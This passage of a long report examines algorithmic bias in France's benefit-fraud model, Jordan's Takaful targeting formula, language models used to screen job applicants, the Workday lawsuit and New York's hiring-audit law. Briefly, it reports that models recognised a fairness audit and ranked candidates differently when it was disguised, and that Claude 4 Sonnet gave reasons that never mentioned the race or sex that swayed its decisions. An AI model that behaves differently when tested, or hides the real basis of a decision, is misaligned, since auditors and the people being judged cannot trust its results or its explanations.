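| Situation in which alimony could be declared | Yes: 1.9 | No: 1.0 |
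| **All six multiplied** | **10.1** | **0.5** |

If their other features are the same, the mother's odds are about 20 times the couple's, so a score of 0.05 for the couple would correspond to about 0.51 for her. She may have filled in every form correctly. The alimony ratio applies whether or not she declared any alimony, so she cannot lower her score by reporting it properly.

The couple's score also depends on which partner is the claimant. If the partner with the job were the claimant and the other partner had no job, the odds would be 1.3 times as high. A possible reason, according to the working group's minutes, is that CAFs often have incomplete or outdated information about claimants' partners who are recorded as not working.

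### Cnaf's study of its own model

In October 2025, Cnaf's statistics department produced a study of the households that the old and new models selected, and sent it to the fund's ethics committee. Some of the organisations challenging the model in court had seats on the committee, and the coalition submitted the study as evidence. The study compared each group's share of all recipient households in 2024 with its share of the top 5% of scores. For the old model, which dated from 2018, it also gave each group's share of the checks the model prompted in 2024.

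The first three columns below come from the coalition's brief. The last column, calculated from them, is the likelihood of such a check for households in the group divided by the likelihood for households outside it, assuming one check per household.

| Households | Share of all households | Share of top 5% of scores | Share of checks | Relative chance of a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving RSA | 13% | 49% | 51% | 7.0 |
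| Headed by a lone parent | 16% | 43% | 49% | 5.0 |
| With a single adult, a foreign national | 8% | 21% | 23% | 3.4 |
| Receiving housing benefit | 41% | 63% | 65% | 2.7 |
| With an unemployed claimant | 10% | 20% | 22% | 2.5 |
| Receiving an allowance for a disabled child | 3.1% | 5.1% | 5.9% | 2.0 |

Lone mothers headed 14% of households but were the subject of 45% of checks. Lone fathers were also over-represented, at about 1% of households and 5% of checks, which suggests that the model was responding to lone parents' circumstances more than to their sex. But well over 90% of the lone parents whom CAFs pay are women, so the burden of the checks falls mostly on women.

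Cnaf told the court that the study was neither reliable nor meaningful. The coalition replied that the study covered every recipient, so the differences could not come from sampling. That reply supports the measured size of the gaps, but the study doesn't show how much of each gap reflects a real difference in overpayments.

The minutes provide that information for lone parents, who account for 27% of long and large overpayments. Under the equal-burden test that journalists used in Sweden, they should also account for 27% of checks, but they account for 49%. Cnaf's figures of 31% and 18% imply that lone parents are about twice as likely as other households to have a long-running overpayment, but they were five times as likely to face a check.

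As with the Swedish model, lone parents may be especially common among the recipients at the very highest risk. The study's shares are not enough to test this, because they don't show how often checks on lone parents find overpayments.

Leaving out the most sensitive features changed little. Lone parents made up 43% of the highest-scoring 5% of recipients under the old model. Under the new model, they make up 43% in the part for earlier periods and 40% in the part for pre-filled declarations. The study used calculated scores, so it could not show whom staff would check under the new model.

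### The ethics committee

The ethics committee first met in March 2025. Its members include representatives of benefit recipients' associations and Cnaf's board, as well as staff and experts in law and technology. The working group used lone parents as a test case and found that the feature describing the adults' employment did not discriminate directly against them. Almost all lone parents fall into that feature's reference category, where the odds ratio is 1. This finding doesn't cover the alimony feature, which nearly doubles the odds in the part of the model for earlier periods.

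The group asked Cnaf to do the same analysis for nationality and disability. La Quadrature du Net (2026) says receiving disability benefits raises a household's score. Cnaf's list of features for the new model doesn't include a disability benefit, but it includes whether a guardian manages the household's file, which may indicate a disability.

According to the minutes, lone parents' share of checks would fall if Cnaf checked more households, because staff would go further down the list. Lone parents would make up around 50% of those checked if Cnaf checked the top 1%, and 40% to 43% if it checked the top 5%. The lower share would make the checks look fairer, even though the number of lone parents checked would rise from about 69,000 to at least 276,000.

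### The case before the Conseil d'État

On 15 October 2024, 15 organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to overturn Cnaf's refusal to stop using the model. La Quadrature du Net's *Application instituting proceedings* (2024) lists the association first, and the other applicants include Amnesty International France and organisations representing disabled people, social workers and the unemployed. Ten more organisations had joined by January 2026, including trade unions and a movement of lone mothers.

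The coalition argues that the model discriminates, uses too much personal data for its purpose, and breaks the EU's rule against decisions based solely on automated processing. The last argument depends on what counts as the decision. Cnaf says it is an inspector's choice to open a check, while the coalition says it is the calculation of the score. The coalition cites a 2023 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice applied the rule to a credit score. Cnaf's working group warned that a court might treat the process as automated if the score largely determined the outcome.

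French discrimination law gives the coalition an argument that the Dutch students didn't have, because its protected characteristics include family situation and vulnerability due to a person's economic situation. If claimants present facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to justify its practice. Cnaf replies that being a student, out of the labour force or on housing benefit is not a protected characteristic. It also argues that household and income data are necessary for calculating benefits. The coalition accepts that use of the data but objects to using them to decide whom to check.

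Cnaf also defends the checks more broadly, saying that they can correct underpayments as well as overpayments. This is true of the checks, but the model is designed to find overpayments. An underpaid household will rank high only if it also resembles households that were overpaid. Cnaf could train a second model to find underpayments.

Cnaf's hardest argument to answer is that a targeted model cannot avoid using economic circumstances, because the benefits most prone to overpayment depend on income. Cnaf's working group concluded that the only alternative was random selection, which would mean giving up targeting. The coalition suggests random checks, or criteria that staff draw up from known patterns of serious fraud. Criteria drawn up by staff would need testing too, since the risk profile that led to discrimination against Dutch students was also written by hand.

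The Défenseur des droits, France's public rights watchdog, gave the court its opinion on 3 October 2025. It found that Cnaf had not shown that checking some protected groups more heavily was a necessary and appropriate way to manage public money and fight fraud. It therefore concluded that Cnaf had failed to show that there was no indirect discrimination. La Quadrature du Net has described the opinion as confirming serious discrimination, but the quoted findings concern only what Cnaf had failed to prove.

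When Cnaf published the new code, the coalition welcomed the disclosure but asked the court to rule against the new model too if it upheld the old one. It also asked the judges to consider referring questions to the EU's Court of Justice. The coalition expected a hearing in spring 2026, but there appears to be no public record of a hearing or ruling by early December. In November, La Quadrature du Net announced a separate case over several thousand checks a year that CAFs carry out at the request of the police, who don't have to justify their suspicions.

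## Jordan's formula for choosing poor households

Jordan uses a formula to decide who gets a benefit, whereas the Dutch, Swedish and French models helped officials decide whose benefits to check. Jordan's Takaful programme, set up with World Bank loans, ranks applicants by an estimate of how poor they are and pays the poorest until the places run out. In 2023 the campaign group Human Rights Watch reported that owning an old car or using a lot of electricity could lower a family's chances of getting the benefit, although many poor families do both. The formula also counted a Jordanian woman with a foreign husband and three children as a household of one.

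### Predicting what a household spends

Where most people work informally, governments rarely have reliable records of income. Many therefore use proxy means testing, which estimates a household's standard of living from things that are easier to observe. According to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026), at least fifty low- and middle-income countries use it to choose who gets cash or other help. The usual procedure has three steps:

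1. Survey staff visit a representative sample of households. They record what each one spends or earns, along with features such as its housing, education and possessions.
2. Analysts fit a regression, a formula that predicts spending from those features.
3. The government collects the same features from applicants, calculates each household's predicted spending and selects those with the lowest figures.

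In its simplest form, the formula is a weighted sum:

$$\text{predicted spending} = w_0 + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \cdots + w_kx_k$$

Each *x* is a feature, such as 1 for a household with a car and 0 for one without, and each *w* is the weight that best fits the survey. The label is better than those in the fraud models because it doesn't depend on an official's suspicion. But two households with the same features get the same prediction, even if they live very differently.

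The exclusion error, or false negative rate, is the share of poor households that the test fails to select. The inclusion error, or false discovery rate, is the share of selected households that are not poor. Exclusion does more serious harm to a poor family because selected households receive money. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) cites average errors of about 72% for exclusion and 37% for inclusion for a basic test in nine African countries. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) puts both errors above 25% in Latin America and other regions.

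Exclusion error can be much higher than inclusion error because predictions vary less than real spending. A formula that explains only some of the differences between households places many of them too close to the average, so few fall below a low poverty line. A government can avoid this by selecting a fixed number of households from the bottom of the ranking. If that number equals the number of poor households, the two errors are equal, because every poor household left out is replaced by one that is not poor.

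### How Takaful ranks applicants

Hickey and Steyn (2024), in *Unified Cash Transfer Program*, describe Takaful as part of Jordan's move from universal bread and energy subsidies to targeted cash transfers. The government launched the program in May 2019, and the National Aid Fund, a state agency, runs it. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) explains how the agency chooses recipients.

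The agency first checks whether a household is eligible. The applicant must be a Jordanian citizen, the household must be below the official poverty line, and its head must not work for the state or the army. A car less than five years old or a business worth 3,000 dinars (about $4,200) rules a family out. The formula then ranks the remaining households using 57 indicators on subjects such as housing, health, education, property, family size and region. About 80% of the data come from a registry linked to 37 government agencies, and applicants supply the rest. If an applicant reports an income higher than the formula's estimate, the agency uses the reported figure.

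In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places. Those that were not selected received a message saying they were "not among the poorest".

The agency refused to release the full list of indicators or their weights, which it said were "constantly changing". It is also unclear to what extent the weights come from a regression. The agency bases the weight for each region on a national household survey, but uses agriculture ministry data for the assumed income from each farm animal. Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute read an official description of the formula and could not tell whether its developers had set the weights by hand.

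### Old cars and high electricity bills

Human Rights Watch conducted 70 interviews between October 2021 and April 2023, including 36 with individuals or families who had applied for Takaful. The interviews show what some of the indicators meant in people's lives, but not how common each problem was. Applicants who were rejected could often only guess why.

Mariam lives in Burbaita, one of the poorest villages in Jordan. Her family received Takaful in 2021 but lost it in 2022, and she blamed their car. They used the car to fetch water, and sometimes could not afford the diesel. Four other interviewees also believed that a car had counted against them, although they needed one for work or to carry water and firewood.

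Suppose car owners in towns spend 100 dinars a month more than people without cars, while car owners in remote villages spend no more than neighbours without cars. If nine in ten car owners live in towns, a regression with a single weight for cars will set it at roughly 90 dinars. That is nearly right for most owners, but it makes a village family with an old car look much better off than an equally poor family without one. Takaful's formula takes account of region, but a regional adjustment alone changes the estimate for every household in a region by the same amount. The formula would need different weights for cars in different places to correct this mistake.

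The agency replied that the weight depends on the car's age and value, and that about 25% of Takaful recipients own a car. So an old car doesn't rule a family out. But the 25% figure doesn't show whether the weight is fair. Judging that would require knowing how many equally poor families outside the programme own cars.

Electricity raises a similar problem, because the agency treats high consumption as a possible sign of higher income. Richer households may well use more on average, but poor families may also keep old appliances that use more power. Their homes can also be harder to keep warm. A 2020 study in Amman found that almost 75% of the low-to-middle-income households surveyed lived in flats with poor thermal insulation, which cost more to heat. Nearly everyone Human Rights Watch asked about electricity used 500 to 600 kWh a month, compared with a median of 300. The agency replied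 that consumption was only a sub-indicator within its measure of housing.

The application form also created errors. Applicants said the website rejected any form on which their expenses exceeded their income. The agency said it allowed expenses up to about 20% above income, a limit it introduced after finding that many applicants declared high expenses and no income. Even under the limit the agency described, Abdelhameed, who earned 250 dinars a month in a coffee shop and had expenses of 460, could have declared at most 300.

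Ten applicants said they had overstated their income or understated their expenses so the website would accept their form. One of them, whom Human Rights Watch calls Ibrahim, had lost his job but entered an income of 300 dinars. Because the agency uses the reported income when it is higher than the estimate, an overstated income could push a family down the ranking.

### Families of women with foreign husbands

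The formula gives larger families a better chance, because 300 dinars a month is 60 dinars per person for a family of five and 300 for someone living alone. However, the agency confirmed that the formula counts only Jordanian members. Jordanian women, unlike Jordanian men, cannot pass their nationality to their spouses and children, with narrow exceptions. Hiba, a Jordanian with a Syrian husband and three children, therefore counts as a household of one. If the agency selects such a family, it pays the minimum of 40 dinars a month, while other families can get up to 136.

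In 2020 an emergency round of Takaful accepted these families. Hiba's family received 136 dinars twice but did not qualify for later rounds. The formula favours households headed by women, and Jordanian law allows a woman with a foreign husband to head one, so that indicator may partly offset her disadvantage, though it would not raise her payment.

The features in the Dutch student profile were only statistically associated with migration background. In Jordan, anyone who knew the citizenship law and the agency's counting rule could have predicted the result. The agency pointed out that these families can apply to the Zakat fund, an Islamic charity programme, but Human Rights Watch says the fund helps few families and usually pays little.

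### What targeting achieves for the money

In a fact sheet, the World Bank estimates that the programme reduced Jordan's poverty rate by 1.4 percentage points in 2021, with more effect per dinar than anything else in the government's budget. The economic argument for targeting doesn't require an accurate formula. Suppose 200 of 1,000 households are poor, and a test makes the average errors from the African study. It selects 89 households, of which 56 are poor. With a budget of 8,900 dinars, the government could pay those 89 households or divide the money among all 1,000:

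| | Households chosen by formula | Equal payment to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Payment per household | 100 dinars | 8.90 dinars |
| Poor households paid | 56 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Share of the money that reaches poor households | 63% | 20% |

The formula gets about three times as much money to poor households, but 144 of them receive nothing. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) provides direct evidence that such formulas do better than random selection, which would have produced errors of 80% in Burkina Faso and 70% in Indonesia. Every statistical method it tested had lower errors on average. The study counted households as poor if their communities had chosen them for help, so the formulas predicted local judgment instead of measured spending.

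Human Rights Watch wants Jordan to move towards benefits for all children, older people and people with disabilities, which require no estimate of income. The consultancy Development Pathways estimates that a modest package would cost 280 million dinars in the first year, rising to slightly above 2% of GDP by 2035. The National Aid Fund budgeted 240 million dinars, or 0.7% of GDP, for its cash programme in 2023. The package would therefore start at a similar cost and grow to about three times that share of GDP, and much of the money would go to families who are not poor. The International Labour Organization argues that governments can find the money by raising new revenue or moving existing funds. The World Bank regards targeting as one of the most cost-effective options for governments that are short of money.

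Another argument against targeting is that households move in and out of poverty faster than the records are updated. Development Pathways' *Building a Comprehensive Social Security System* (2025) reports that more than 70% of the Jordanian households in the poorest fifth in 2017 were not in it in 2010. This is a serious problem for a list based on an old survey, but less so for Takaful, which regularly updates much of its data from government records.

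Much of the exclusion in Jordan came from the limited budget and would have happened with any formula. Human Rights Watch's *Jordan Should Take Social Protection All the Way* (2023) cites a government finding that around 580,000 households were below the poverty line in 2022. Takaful had 120,000 places, so it would have missed 79% of these households even if every recipient had been poor. A Jordanian planning document, *Stakeholder Engagement Plan (SEP)* (2026), puts the programme's coverage at over 60% of "the most vulnerable". But it also reports that only 42% of the poorest fifth benefited from any social programme in 2022, so the 60% must refer to a narrower group or a later date.

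The cash may also change less than its supporters hope. *Harnessing Administrative Data for Impact* (2025) compared recipients with similar households over time. It found gains in employment among heads of household and in children's school enrolment, but limited success in raising income or assets.

### The programme up to 2026

Jordan has kept the formula and plans to use it more widely. In 2021 the agency stopped using the ranking to set payment amounts, after complaints that they were arbitrary and confusing. But in 2024 the government approved a plan to use the registry for five more services, including health insurance and energy support, according to the World Bank's *Jordan's National Aid Fund Cash Transfer Program* (2024).

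The World Bank's *Resilient and Sustainable Social Protection Program (RSSP)* (2025) describes a new programme with $400 million in financing that aims to expand the registry to 75% of the population and provide 150,000 people with health insurance through an "upgraded national welfare formula". A family misjudged because of its car could then lose health insurance as well as cash. The Bank acknowledges part of this danger in its *Environmental and Social Systems Assessment (ESSA)* (2025), which warns of unequal benefits if officials do not refine the formula accurately or apply it transparently. Ammon News' *World Bank disburses $111mln to Jordan's Social Protection Program* (2026) reported in January that the launch of the new registry had slipped from the end of 2025 to June 2026.

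The number of recipients has grown. In November 2026 the National Aid Fund's director said about 250,000 families, with nearly 1.2 million members, received monthly aid (Khaberni's *250 ألف أسرة أردنية تتلقى معونات شهرية من صندوق المعونة الوطنية*, 2026). Payments still ranged from 40 to 136 dinars that September, when the director said the budget could meet every application (Saraya News' *من 40 إلى 136 دينارا .. المعونة الوطنية توضح قيمة الدعم النقدي للأسر*). If it can, a family's place in the ranking matters less than it did in 2022, but the eligibility rules and the count of household members matter as much as before. ERF's *Does Social Protection in Jordan Ensure Coverage for Vulnerable Groups?* (2026), a policy brief based on a 2025 survey, found that social protection coverage still varied by nationality.

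### Errors in the ranking and errors in the records

The agency had enough data to look for some of these problems itself. By June 2020 the Takaful database held verified information on over a million households, according to the World Bank's *US$374 Million to Provide Cash Assistance to Poor and Vulnerable Households* (2020). If its records identified foreign spouses, the agency could have compared how often it selected Jordanian women with foreign husbands and Jordanian men with foreign wives. But the analyst would have had to include foreign family members in household size, because comparing households of the same *recorded* size would have matched Hiba with women living alone and might have found no difference.

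Testing the weights for cars and electricity requires a measure of how people actually live, which the national household survey provides. The agency could apply the formula to the surveyed households and calculate, for each group:

$$\text{average error} = \text{average predicted spending} - \text{average actual spending}$$

A positive result for car owners in remote villages would mean that the formula makes them look richer than they are. The World Bank had already used this survey in a simulation, and the government said the results showed that the formula approximated poverty well. But a formula can be accurate overall and still be very wrong for a small group. The same test would work for households in badly insulated flats only if the survey also recorded insulation.

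Comparing groups would not have revealed that applicants had changed their incomes to get past the website, because the comparison would have used the false figures. It would also have missed who really owned the cars in Burbaita, where neighbours had registered six or seven cars in the name of one community activist so that they could qualify for help. Some tenants shared an electricity meter with other households, so a bill might not show what one family used. People who never applied because they had no smartphone or could not manage the form would be missing from a comparison of applicants.

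Households could report such errors during home visits or by appealing. The World Bank says applicants can see their score and the reasons for their exclusion, but a widow whom Human Rights Watch calls Fatima said the agency rejected her appeal without explaining why. In a 2020 survey of applicants by the agency and UNICEF, 67% did not know that Takaful had a helpline. The agency received about 100,000 appeals between January and October 2022 and had 107 employees working on the programme. It says it responded to 98% of grievances but does not say how many led it to correct a mistake.

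## Hiring software and language models

Employers use software to rank job applicants, much as Jordan uses a formula to rank families. Some now use large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and can answer questions about a résumé. When researchers gave 14 of these models identical applications under different names, the only model from 2023 favoured white and male applicants. None of the newer models did, and most favoured Black or female applicants. The best-known US lawsuit over hiring software is against the company Workday, and no court has yet decided whether its tools are biased.

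### From matching tools to language models

A matching tool compares a résumé with a job posting and scores how well they fit. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes three Workday features of roughly this kind. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants recruiters might want to reconsider. If developers train such a tool on earlier hiring decisions, it can copy the recruiters' prejudices, as the British medical school's admissions program apparently copied those of its staff.

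A language model can screen applicants without training on the employer's own records. A recruiter writes an instruction, called a prompt, that asks for a yes or no, a score or a ranking, and adds the job description and a résumé. There is no list of features or weights to inspect, so researchers mostly test these models by changing the résumé and comparing the answers.

### How a résumé audit works

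Economists developed this method to test human recruiters. They send employers fictitious applications that differ only in the name or another signal of group membership, and count the replies. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes a 2004 experiment in Boston and Chicago in which applications with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. In a later experiment with more than 83,000 applications, Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

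Gao and colleagues put language models in the recruiter's place. They built 24,024 pairs of profiles for about 6,000 real entry-level vacancies, with one Black and one white name in each pair, and asked each model whether to advance the candidate to a phone interview. Only pairs with two different answers affect the result. If *b* is the number of pairs in which only the white candidate advances, *c* the number in which only the Black candidate does, and *n* the number of all pairs, then:

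$$\text{gap} = \frac{b-c}{n}$$

For GPT-3.5-turbo, OpenAI's model from 2023, this is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points in favour of white names.

Because the two applications are otherwise identical, a difference in base rates cannot explain the gap, though it might in the COMPAS or Swedish data. But the method detects only the effect of the signal the researchers change. If a model lowers the score of everyone who has taken a few years off work, both versions of a résumé lose the same number of points, even if far more women than men have such gaps. The risk profile for Dutch students would have passed a name-swapping audit because it did not use names.

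### Audits that point in opposite directions

Gao and colleagues made a similar comparison for sex, with 48,048 pairs. These are their results for five of the models, with gaps in percentage points:

| Model | Release | Racial gap | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 for white names | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | No clear gap | 5.80 for women |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.61 for Black names | 1.85 for women |
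| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 3.01 for Black names | 0.84 for women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | No clear gap | No clear gap |

The researchers suggest that developers first overcorrected when training bias out of their models and later became more precise. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it, and only one of the models they studied dates from before 2024.

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found a gap in favour of men when five models estimated salaries from résumés. The study used 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups. Every model's average estimate was higher for men, by 0.98% to 2.82%. GPT-4o-mini estimated men's pay $899 higher on average, although it had favoured women for interviews in the other audit.

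The two results are less contradictory than they look. A model asked to estimate pay may repeat what men and women actually earn. The résumés in the salary audit also differed in wording as well as name, with words such as "empathetic" in the women's versions and "decisive" in the men's. In a test on 300 résumés with the same wording for both sexes, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models when they were prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four when prompted to act as a senior expert.

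The results of earlier audits, which Keita and colleagues review, also differ. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three models that match texts by converting them into numbers, and found that they favoured women's names in only 11.1% of cases. An and colleagues (2025) had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés. The model gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones. An audit that reports only one figure for race and one for sex could miss the lower scores for Black men.

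The most sceptical study is *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026). It tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with 40,726 requests about applicants for jobs, loans and medical care. None of its 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of comparisons. In shortlisting for jobs, the gap was 0.2 percentage points, which could easily have been chance.

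The researchers also found that models can detect an audit. Given one profile under four names, the models ranked all four candidates equally every time, and when asked what the request was for, their answers usually described a test of fairness or bias. But the rankings were also equal when the four copies differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't prove that the models had a hidden preference. To disguise the test, the researchers mixed candidates of different quality. Race then made no detectable difference to the hiring rankings, but the candidate listed first gained about a tenth of a place. The study used only 12 profiles for each type of decision and very short prompts, so the results may differ with the longer prompts a real employer might write.

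Names can also affect a decision indirectly. In Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues' *Bias in the Tails* (2026), four models wrote nearly a million résumé summaries. The facts in the summaries stayed largely the same whatever the name, but the evaluative language sometimes changed. In a simulated hiring process, those changes made decisions less stable in both directions instead of consistently hurting one group, so a comparison of group averages might miss the effect.

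### What happened when prompts became realistic

Most audits use prompts that leave out the company, its culture and how selective it is. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether these details matter. They gave models up to 120 real résumés from information technology, changing only the names and pronouns to suggest that the candidate was a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. Marks works at Anthropic, which makes Claude, one of the models they tested.

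With a simple prompt, the instructions appeared to work. The researchers then named Meta as the employer and added the job locations and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The table shows the gaps in interview rates in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions using figures from the paper's appendix. A positive number means that Black or female applicants had the higher interview rate.

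| Model | Simple prompt, race | Meta prompt, race | Meta prompt, sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.1 | 8.9 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 2.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 2.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.3 |

This bias ran against white and male applicants, unlike the familiar pattern of discrimination in hiring, and it also appeared with descriptions of General Motors and Palantir. The researchers suspected that Meta's language about diversity was responsible, but the gaps were about as large after they deleted it, and they did not find the cause.

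No wording of the instructions worked reliably either. One was a short reminder that discrimination is illegal. Another ruled out favouring historically disadvantaged groups and warned of legal consequences. With that instruction, Mistral's racial gap was 4 points, compared with 13 to 15 with the others, but Gemini's was still 11. The remaining gaps are hard to defend as compensation for discrimination elsewhere, because these employers had told the model not to compensate.

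The paper reports no measurable racial bias once three of the commercial models were asked to give brief reasons before answering, although its appendix shows that GPT-4o still chose Black applicants about 4 percentage points more often than white ones. When the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the average gaps were between 5 and 8 points. Such gaps matter more when few people get an interview. With one of the instructions, GPT-4o accepted 12.6% of the Black applicants and 6.3% of the white ones.

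Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés depending on the applicant's race or sex, but its reasoning never mentioned either. In one case it accepted "Tamika Williams", citing transferable skills from a military career, and rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly for lacking experience at a modern technology company.

Removing names would not have solved the problem. The researchers took anonymous résumés and added membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). Mistral and Gemma-3 12B favoured the résumés listing Howard or Morehouse by an average of 7.6 points. A college can reveal race, as postcodes can in other models, though it may also suggest other things about an applicant.

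### Correcting the model from the inside

Instead of relying on instructions, Karvonen and Marks changed the model's internal calculations. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. The correction has four steps:

1. Run the model on invented decision scenarios that differ in the person's race, and average the activations separately for Black and white people.
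2. Subtract one average from the other, after adjusting for how much each number normally varies. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction **u** that tracks race.
3. Find the two groups' average positions along this direction and take the midpoint, *b*.
4. When the model reads a real résumé, move its activations **v** to that midpoint:

$$\mathbf{v}' = \mathbf{v} - (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{u} - b)\,\mathbf{u}$$

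The term **v** · **u** is the résumé's position along the direction. If the average position is 3 for Black applicants and 1 for white ones, the formula moves every résumé to 2 and leaves the rest of its activations unchanged. The researchers did the same for sex, in every layer.

They tested the correction on the four models whose internal workings are open, Mistral and the three Gemma models. With the Meta prompt, the average racial gap fell below 1 point in all four. The correction also reduced the gaps caused by college names, although the directions came from scenarios without college names. The paper's summary says the remaining bias was "always below 2.5%", but this is true only of averages over the four instructions. With one instruction, Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points.

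The correction also lowered scores on a general-knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. More important for an employer, it raised the share of applicants that Gemma-3 12B accepted from 54% to 67%. The model had accepted 59% of Black applicants before, so the correction did more than bring white applicants up to that rate. Employers who use GPT-4o or Claude over the internet can't make such a correction themselves, because they have no access to the activations.

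### Mobley v. Workday

None of these audits tested Workday's tools. Derek Mobley sued the company in a federal court in California, and other applicants later joined him. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), they claim that the tools rely on biased training data or copy employers' earlier discrimination. The proposed classes allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability.

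In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to bring their age claims together as a collective action. Mobley had to meet only a "low bar" for this, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). More than 15,000 people joined. In June 2026 the judge also let claims under California law proceed, as reported in Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. But a judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's own bias tests, so the applicants will not see them.

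On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age collective and refuse to certify the other classes, which it said could include millions of people. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions", since each employer chooses which features to switch on and whom to reject. Workday says that two companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and that there is no evidence the features had scored most people in the collective. It adds that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on what had caused the rejections.

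The last point is a serious problem for the age claim, because nobody can compare selection rates by age without knowing applicants' ages. Workday also argues that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that did not. This argument is weaker, because statements from people who were turned down cannot show whether the features made rejection more likely. Judge Rita Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. The hearing concerns whether applicants can sue as a group. No court has found that Workday's tools are biased.

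### New York City's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to have certain hiring tools audited for bias within a year before using them, and to publish a summary. The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{group's selection rate}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and a hiring tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The women's selection rate divided by the men's is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8, which just meets the US four-fifths guideline. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish this ratio but doesn't set a minimum.

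If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a difference among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median, but men get 16 of the 20 highest scores. The published ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, the ratio for women is 0.04 / 0.16 = 0.25.

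The law covers only sex and race or ethnicity, so an audit wouldn't test the age claims against Workday. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. They may also pool data from several employers, even though one employer may set a much higher threshold than another. The ratio doesn't show whether the tool picked people who could do the job.

Missing data can change the result. Suppose that another 50 people applied in the first example without giving their sex. If all were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 / 150, and their ratio 0.53. If it advanced them all, the rate would be 90 / 150 and the ratio 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work at the ACLU, collected 116 audits and found that 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. They calculated the worst case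 for each ratio as above and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, compared with 28% if the missing applicants resembled the others. Some audits did not use real applicants, and one used randomly generated scores.

Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a study of 267 employers that found only 14 audit reports and 12 of the notices that the law requires. The researchers suspected that companies were withholding unfavourable audits, because a lawyer may advise that breaking this law is less risky than publishing evidence for a discrimination suit. However, the law applies only when a tool plays the predominant role in a decision, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does, so the low numbers don't prove that most of them broke the law.

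In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for the law and called its enforcement "ineffective", the law firm DLA Piper reports in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The comptroller's office said in a newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025) that the department had particular difficulty when employers did not disclose that they used AI. Applicants rejected by an undisclosed tool have little reason to complain about it. Timko and Schmidt report that the department agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a blog post for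 a consultancy that carries out these bias audits.

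## What fairness tests missed in these cases, and why

Some of the models in the nine cases would have passed standard fairness tests, and others would have failed. Either way, understanding the result required a fact from outside the test.

| Case | Result of a standard test | Fact outside the test | Who knew it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hospital programme | Scores nearly calibrated against cost | Black patients get less care when equally ill | Health researchers |
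| COMPAS | Similar precision, very different error rates | Arrests depend on policing as well as offending | Criminologists, statisticians |
| Allegheny County | Small racial gaps in children's individual scores | Screeners see one score per household, and public records cover poorer families more fully | Screeners, ACLU auditors |
| Dutch parents and students | For students in 2019, nearly equal high-risk rates by origin | Nearly all the students whom lawyers defended had a migration background | Students' lawyers, journalists |
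| Sweden | Every group passed the agency's own procedure | Women made no more mistakes than men in random checks | The agency, its inspectorate, journalists |
| Amsterdam | Wrongful flags about equal by nationality after reweighting | The bias reversed on new applications, and the label recorded caseworkers' opinions | City staff, benefit recipients |
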